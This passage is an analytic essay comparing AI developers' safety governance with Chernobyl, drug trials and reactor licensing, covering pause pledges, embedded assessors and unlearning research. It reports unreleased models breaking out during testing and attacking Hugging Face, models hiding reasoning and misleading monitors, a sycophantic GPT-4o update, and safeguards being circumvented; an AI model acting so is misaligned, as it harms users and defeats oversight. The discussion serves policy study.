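The operators broke one more rule when they changed the test plan on the spot, without approval, because they couldn't get the power up to 700 megawatts. INSAG regarded this as the worst of their actions. In its words, they "did not stop and think". The reactor was by then in a state that no procedure described and no independent body had analysed. INSAG thought they should have stopped the test and had any change properly reviewed.

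I find the most persuasive part of the case against the operators to be that they knew they had missed the planned conditions by a wide margin, because this doesn't depend on what they knew about the rods. Dyatlov argued that the plan's lower figure was not mandatory, but that only shows that the plan was badly written. A stopping rule would have specified what the crew should do if the power fell below 700 megawatts.

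### The evidence for schedule pressure

INSAG's account contains no order to hurry. The test was hours late because the grid controller wanted electricity. The crew also had to wait for Dyatlov that evening, according to an unsigned HWiNFO compilation of testimony. In the same compilation, witnesses disagreed about why the power was so low. Two said Dyatlov had ordered a reduction to 200 megawatts and the shift supervisor had protested. Dyatlov, who later went to prison for his part in the accident, denied it.

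The crew may still have felt pressure to finish, because the reactor was about to close for maintenance, earlier tests had not solved the problem, and another chance might have been a long way off. This is a reasonable guess, but the timetable alone doesn't prove it.

There is better evidence that the need for electricity affected safety long before that night. The designers wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel, which is why the void coefficient became so strongly positive. They also designed the emergency system to lower the power in a controlled way in most emergencies rather than shut the reactor down completely, because the grid depended on plants like this one. Shteynberg's commission criticised them for putting the electricity supply ahead of nuclear safety. INSAG concluded that the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production.

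The common account is right that the operators overrode their own test plan, but pressure for production had already shaped the limits they were supposed to respect. The ban on steady operation below 700 megawatts, a higher minimum number of control rods and a much faster shutdown system all came after the accident.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

AI companies write their own limits, so they can change them. With version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

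Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research. Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply.

The argument about competitors is serious, but any company in a close race can use it, and safeguards are under the most pressure in a close race. A promise that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead will seldom require that company to give up much. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

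That title turned out to be too strong, because Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model in November. The company also changed its policy openly and in advance, unlike the crew at Chernobyl. But outsiders could have held Anthropic to its old promise, and now they can only hope it chooses to pause again.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI has kept its rule about halting development, but its Preparedness Framework lets it lower its own requirements in an area if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

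The logic of the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less if criminals can get the same help from another. The clause is much better than an improvised exception, because OpenAI wrote the conditions before it needed them and has to tell the public when it uses them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause yet.

The conditions are weaker than they look, though. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be stricter. The condition about overall risk also fails if several companies apply it separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of a serious attack in a year, and that ten other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding an independent 1 percent chance. Each could fairly call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to nearly 19 percent.

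OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change. In late July it had also disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). OpenAI still describes the framework as the basis of its approach. Dividing the work this way may be harmless, but the director general of the IAEA, in his foreword to INSAG-7, listed unclear lines of responsibility among the critical factors that led to the Chernobyl accident. The timing was also poor, because OpenAI had just learned about the Hugging Face attack and was about to announce that Astra might be Critical.

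### What employees and California allege

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that executives will put profits first, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead the people monitoring them about it. Some sources think that researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

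The article reports what anonymous sources fear executives will do, not a case in which executives overruled a safety limit. Still, these sources see evidence that outsiders don't, and at Chernobyl the engineers who had found the defect in the rods were right.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a stronger accusation when he sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 16 November 2026, claiming that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and says the attack was one of at least 80 known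 incidents.

The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models. Bonta wants a court to order the company to test safely and pay for its violations, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

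Chernobyl is a reason to wait for better evidence. INSAG's first report relied on people who had reason to protect the reactor's reputation, and INSAG took six years to correct it. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI. Bonta is trying to win a case, and he says he hasn't received the documents that would settle it. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI may have to produce records of who knew about the weaknesses in its testing environment, and when. Those records would be much better evidence about pressure than either side's public statements.

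### Releases that companies withheld

The companies have also made real sacrifices. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and held back its largest training run for part of the summer. According to Mills, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. A company that cared only about revenue would presumably have released some of them. OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow releases further, and Anthropic told her that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

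These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure. But they don't show that the companies would hold back if a rival released a comparable model first, the situation that both Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's clause address. A company can also use a withheld model to earn money or speed up its own research, so it gives up less by withholding a model than by not training it.

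A limit that applies only at release would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the models that carried it out were unreleased and broke out while OpenAI was testing them. Some people would like companies to keep their most advanced models internal permanently, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

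## Who authorizes each step

A company is more likely to keep to a limit if it needs outside approval to exceed it. Drug trials and reactor startups only partly work this way, despite their reputation. Regulators approve the plan for a trial, but the people running it usually decide when to raise the dose. Some countries' regulators approve each major rise in a reactor's power, but the American regulator makes one decision before the reactor starts. AI developers mostly authorize their own steps, although outside assessors have begun to examine some of their work from the inside.

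### Approving a plan and approving a dose

In the United States, a drug company sends the FDA its animal results and the protocol for the first trial. The trial may begin if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days and an ethics committee approves the protocol. The FDA can stop dosing at any later time by imposing a clinical hold. After each cohort, doctors from the company and the clinic review the results and choose the next step within the approved protocol, normally without needing approval from the FDA or the ethics committee.

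This helps explain why the FDA wanted exact doses from Rogatko's group, whose design calculated them during the trial. The agency has the most control over escalation when it reviews the protocol, and without exact doses it would have been approving only a formula for choosing them.

Larger, later trials usually have independent monitoring boards. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so somebody else has to compare the groups as results come in. If the company did so, it might change the trial to suit the early results. The board, made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug, sees the unblinded data and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. The company decides, though it would struggle to defend ignoring a warning. Under FDA guidance from 2006, small early trials, where doctors can watch each participant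 closely, generally don't need a board unless the risk is unusually high.

In Rennes, the French regulator, ANSM, authorized the trial in June 2015, and an ethics committee approved it soon afterwards. The protocol allowed daily doses of up to 100 milligrams. Two companies, Bial and Biotrial, made the later decisions without needing anyone else's agreement, including the move to 50 milligrams before they had drug levels from the previous cohort. Biotrial told ANSM about the injuries on 14 January 2016, three days after the last dose, and French government inspectors later criticized the delay.

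Outside approval works only if the reviewers ask the right questions. An independent board might have asked why the trial needed to go so far above the 5 milligrams that blocked nearly all the enzyme. But ANSM could have asked the same about the 100-milligram limit before the trial began, and it authorized the protocol anyway.

### One decision or several for a reactor

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes its main decision before startup. At Vogtle 3 in Georgia, it found in August 2022 that the company had met the acceptance criteria in its licence. Workers loaded the fuel that October, and the company then managed the tests up to full power itself. In earlier decades, the NRC often issued a licence limited to 5 percent power and decided separately on full power.

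The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. Its rules give them the same access as regular employees, subject to the same security and radiation precautions, and forbid the plant to warn staff that an inspector is coming. It moves inspectors to another site after several years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

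The agency doesn't always use this power. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, to check the reactor vessel's lid for cracks. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC's wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

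Finland and France require additional approvals during startup. At Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish regulator separately approved fuel loading and first criticality, and the owner then needed permission to pass 5, 30 and 60 percent power. At Flamanville 3, a French reactor of the same EPR design, the regulator had to approve first criticality and then going above 25 and 80 percent power. The two regulators chose different levels for the same type of reactor, so the levels are partly a matter of judgment.

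Requiring consent at a set power level lets the regulator see how the plant has behaved before it goes higher. It can also delay the owner, whose finished plant may stand idle while officials read test reports. Too few reactors have started up under either system to show which is safer. The conditions at Vermont Yankee fell between the two, because the NRC had time to object at each hold but the plant did not need its permission to continue.

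### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI has internal gates that resemble these consents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use inside the company and release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI's own people decide whether it can take the next step. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, oversees these decisions. As in the Rennes drug trial, the people who approve a step also want to take it.

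The committee may be a stronger check than this suggests. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that allow the committee to halt a release. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The day after he joined the nonprofit's board, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano wants outsiders to judge every developer by behavior they can verify.

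Outsiders can't yet verify much of the committee's work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group monitoring the restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight the attorneys general sought. It argues that the nonprofit must answer for the handling of the Hugging Face attack, including how quickly OpenAI resumed training after fixing only part of the problem.

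### Assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
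|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning |
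| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", with findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a safety case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards a model for undermining its safeguards, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so while being used inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If models recognize when they are being tested, the answer to the second question could be falsely reassuring, but evidence on the other three might expose the error.

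Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, but it cannot stop a training run.

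Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from the public version. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so the public report could omit what Transluce learns about the models people have most reason to worry about.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

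Suppose OpenAI approves one employee in ten, chosen at random, to speak to assessors, and only three employees know about a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them is on the approved list is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent. A company that wanted to hide the flaw could leave all three off the list. Assessors may ask to speak to others, but they would have to know whom to ask for.

thezvi notes that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The footnotes to OpenAI's announcement also concede that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that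 assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The assessors also depend on employees who feel free to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but their concern is plausible whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less than they are allowed to.

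Time is another limit. At its recent pace of releases, OpenAI will probably have one or two newer models in use before Apollo finishes its four months.

### Earlier pilots and Anthropic's arrangements

The November terms improve on an earlier pilot in one respect, by letting Apollo and Transluce explain how OpenAI's removal of sensitive information affects their conclusions. In the pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied them and lent them devices that never left the building. The pilot produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently reveal that it had done so.

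The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. By then, OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run and begun releasing Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but the public may then learn of a weakness only after the company has taken its next step. A regulator who received the findings immediately could act on them without making the flaw public.

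Anthropic hosted the first embedded assessment in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Amodei has since committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, whether or not its rivals do the same.

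Anthropic still decides for itself when to scale up. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment about whether a model needed stronger safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the company's board, but it does not sign off on each training run.

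Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and want developers to explain any refusal. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a senior employee who must respond to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, and eventually to a government agency. NRC inspectors already work roughly this way, except that they report to the government from the start.

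### Public commitments and legal powers

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

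If the industry adopted the common capability thresholds that OpenAI proposes, someone would have to write the standards and judge the evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has left open how the standards would be enforced and what role governments would play. A standards body controlled by the companies could make their promises easier to compare, but it would have the same conflict of interest as its members.

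The law goes further in Europe than in the United States. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires an annual independent audit, but developers don't need either state's approval for a training run.

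These laws also cover internal use less fully than release. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the European and Californian rules. The framework covers models the company has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

| Who decides or checks | Independence | Information | Power to stop | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
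| Company and investigators in a drug trial | None | All results available so far | Yes | Usually after the trial |
| Drug regulator | High | Protocol and reports of serious harm | Yes | Little about early trials |
| NRC | High | Inspectors with the access of plant employees | Yes | Regular inspection reports |
| Finnish and French nuclear regulators | High | Test results before each consent | Yes, by withholding consent | Main decisions |
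| OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders | None | Everything the company records | Yes | Mostly what they choose |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partial | Company reports and assessors' findings | Yes, over releases | Little |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Partial | What OpenAI grants | No | Their own reports, with material removed |
| European Commission | High | Documents and tests on request | Yes, over models on the European market | Mostly at its discretion |

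Nobody in the AI rows combines independence, inside information and the power to stop a training run. The assessors have better information than any government but can only report what they find. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it would struggle to learn what the model had done inside an American company before release. NRC inspectors have access and the backing of an agency with legal power, but that was not enough at Davis-Besse.

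### Licensing each stage of training

*Certified Safe* is the most detailed proposal for closing this gap. It would require a company to get government approval at a series of gates, from planning a large model to releasing it. For most large projects, a board of independent experts and officials would decide at each gate and adjust its scrutiny to the novelty of the design and the company's experience. The regulator and the company would first agree on what the company must prove. The company would then run experiments to prove it, and the regulator would check the results and the capability forecasts discussed earlier.

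The proposal borrows most of this from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft. Licensing could suit advanced AI because few companies can afford the largest models, and they all develop them in roughly the same order. It would also give the government information that only developers now have. By requiring security before training begins, the regulator could reduce the risk that someone steals the model or that a company uses it irresponsibly before release.

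*Certified Safe* pointed in 2024 to only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. In January 2025, 67 people died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. The 2024 count also leaves out the 346 people who died in Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified that plane after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator with too few experts would also be tempted to delegate certification work to the companies it regulates.

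A harder problem is deciding what a company must prove. Aircraft engineers can list most of the ways a wing fails, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model could cause harm, or a reliable experiment for each one. If a regulator certified a model using an incomplete list, people might trust the model more than the evidence justified.

A company could also secretly use a model before it had permission. Even an honest company could cause harm between gates, since *Certified Safe* places most safety experiments after training and before approval for release. A release licence would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. A training licence would have helped only if it had required secure test environments and someone had checked them. An embedded assessor with an employee's access could do that checking, so licensing and embedded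 assessment would work better together.

Companies are likely to object most strongly to the delay. If a regulator took 60 days at each of three gates, each model would take about six months longer to develop, and OpenAI has been releasing new versions about every two months. *Certified Safe* assumed much slower releases, and would probably exempt small changes to existing models from review by a board. But small changes from repeated reinforcement learning can add up to a large one. People who worry about foreign competitors would see the six-month delay as the main drawback, though those who want to slow AI down would welcome it.

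Licensing also requires choosing who does the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of one developer's blueprint for regulation, notes that the blueprint relies on private assessors. It argues that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. It also calls for developers to be liable for severe harm, because other duties mean little without consequences.

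A regulator could start with a weaker requirement than a licence. Developers might have to submit their test results and plans a fixed time before each large run. They could go ahead after that time unless the regulator objected, as with a first drug trial in the United States. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for this review. The scheme would burden developers little when the regulator had no concerns, but an overworked regulator could let a dangerous run go ahead by failing to object in time.

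Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug and required its approval before the drug could be sold.

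## What can be undone after a reactor, a drug or an AI model has gone a step too far

Advance approval matters most for steps that nobody can undo. Undoing a step can mean stopping the cause of the harm, stopping the harm itself, or returning to the earlier state. A doctor who stops a drug removes the cause, but the patient may still get worse and may never fully recover.

### Heat after a reactor shuts down

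A scram normally stops the chain reaction within seconds. In a typical water-cooled reactor the control rods are fully in after two to five seconds, and the shutdown that raised the power at Chernobyl was the result of an unusual design. But nobody can switch off the residual heat from the fission products in the fuel. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a share of the reactor's power before shutdown, is

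0.0622 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The table applies it to Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, on the assumption that it had run for a year.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 83 megawatts |
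| 1 hour | 1.0% | 14 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 6 megawatts |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 2 megawatts |

More detailed calculations put a reactor's heat an hour after shutdown at up to 1.5 percent of full power. The heat left after a day can still boil away about nine tonnes of water an hour, so someone has to keep supplying water for weeks.

Stopping a reactor's chain reaction does not always prevent harm. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck Fukushima Daiichi, and the three reactors that were running shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so diesel generators started up to run the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Fuel in Unit 1 began to melt that evening, and the other two reactors lost their cooling over the next three days.

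An undamaged reactor can be running again within days of an ordinary scram, but operators can't return a plant to its earlier state after a meltdown. The owner of the Fukushima plant estimates that about 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris remain in the three damaged reactors. It retrieved its first sample of the debris, weighing less than a gram, in November 2024.

### Drugs that keep working after they leave the blood

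For most drugs, the share left in the body after time t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life, so about 3 percent remains after five half-lives. Investigators usually wait about that long, a period they call washout, before switching a volunteer to another treatment.

A drug with a six-hour half-life washes out of the body in little more than a day. Leflunomide, an arthritis drug, can take up to two years to fall to a negligible level, but doctors can shorten this to about 11 days by giving cholestyramine, which traps leflunomide in the gut.

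A drug's effect can outlast its presence in the blood. Aspirin has a half-life of about 20 minutes, so only 0.2 percent is left after three hours. But aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that form clots, and platelets can't make more of it. The body replaces about a tenth of its platelets each day, so roughly 70 percent are still disabled three days after a dose. If a trial drug worked this way, staff who stopped dosing at the first sign of harm would still have to care for patients for several days while the effect wore off.

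An antidote can wear off before the drug it counteracts. Naloxone reverses an overdose of opioids such as methadone, but its half-life is about an hour, while methadone's is often about a day. With those half-lives, 6 percent of the naloxone and 89 percent of the methadone remain after four hours, so the patient may stop breathing again.

The damage can also outlast both the drug and its binding, as it did in the fialuridine trial.

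### Rolling back and withdrawing an AI model

A developer can pause a training run and return to a checkpoint, and thezvi notes that OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases call for this ability. The restored model has exactly the same weights as before, a more complete recovery than doctors can offer a patient. Moving users back to an earlier model takes longer.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such reversal. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started moving everyone back to the previous version, which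 took about 24 hours.

The update had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself. Together they weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery. Standard tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The rollback restored the earlier version of the model but could not undo the effects of conversations users had already had. If someone had stopped taking a medicine because the flattering version encouraged them to, restoring the earlier version did not help them.

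A developer can also withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that evening that messaged the model about once a minute. The model answered at 9:58 pm Eastern time and was unavailable at 9:59.

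Access returned on 1 July, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The suspension may have reduced the danger only a little, because Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but anyone with access to those models can check this finding.

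Users can make a withdrawal harder to sustain. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored access for paying subscribers. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI was replacing an old product and had not declared it dangerous. If it had, it might have kept the model offline despite the protests. Still, a longer observation window after release makes withdrawal harder by giving users more time to become attached to a model.

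### Weights and methods that nobody can recall

None of this works once other people have the weights, whether the developer shared them or someone stole them. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta had no way to delete the copies. Anyone with a copy can run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals.

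Methods spread too, even when companies keep them secret. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed the reasoning model o1 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which had comparable scores, and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek's researchers already knew from o1 that such a model was possible.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its capabilities index, the gap is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking.

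Four months is therefore a rough and probably generous estimate of how long one developer can be the only one to have reached a new step, since rivals with closed models may catch up sooner. A 90-day wait would use up three quarters of that time. Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI is due to last four months, and by then an open-weight model may have the same general ability without OpenAI's monitoring. The four-month lag is an average over many tests, and it could shrink if the leading companies slowed down and the others did not.

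Developers can release a model's weights in steps. OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest and watching for misuse. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest, two graduate students published a copy of it they had trained themselves.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

If a model has learned something dangerous, its developer may try to remove it. Retraining without the offending data would certainly remove it, but Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that this is not feasible for large models. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers.

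A language model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. The model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. If unlearning changes the last stage of the model so that a piece of stored information raises every score equally, that information no longer affects the output but is still in the model.

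*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is possible and then tested for it. The researchers trained a small decoder to read answers directly from a model's internal layers, and tested it on questions it had not been trained on. One question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After three different unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from all three.

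Goel and colleagues found that, with each of the main unlearning methods, a simple probe could tell from a model's internal activity which texts it was supposed to have forgotten. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge remains, since recognizing a text is easier than reproducing it. A survey, *SoK* (2025), also concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge, and reports that harmless training on related material can bring it back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that, in experiments with logical clauses, even unrelated training could bring knowledge back, and that this training moved the weights back almost exactly along the path that unlearning had taken. A customer who adapts an unlearned model for an innocent purpose might therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

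Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better than trying to remove it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models whose developers had filtered such material out of the pretraining data withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times the resistance of the best fixes applied after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a much smaller advantage for removing whole documents. An attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with a leading unlearning method, or 13 times as much if the developer had removed individual tokens. This advantage grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) more than doubled the resistance of filtered models by also suppressing the topic during pretraining.

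These figures measure how much effort an attacker needs, and filtering doesn't make a model permanently safe. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. The attacker may find it harder to get suitable text than to pay for the computers.

Developers can also make unlearning last by training a new model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a model trained this way picked up the removed ability about as slowly as a model that had never seen the data, presumably because it had learned only the abilities the unlearned model still showed. This takes more training, and a developer that controls its weights can do it for the next version but not for copies that other people already hold.

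### Traits that pass to later models

Companies often train models on text that earlier models wrote, so a flaw may remain after the model that had it is withdrawn. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on traits even through text that looks harmless, which researchers call subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and kept only the numbers. A second model trained on those lists then tended to name cats as its favorite animal.

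Researchers still dispute how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One model mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13 percent without a system prompt, compared with 9 percent before training.

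Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, and also between models with different architectures, though their models were tiny by current standards. The effect was far stronger between copies of the same model, where 97 percent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point.

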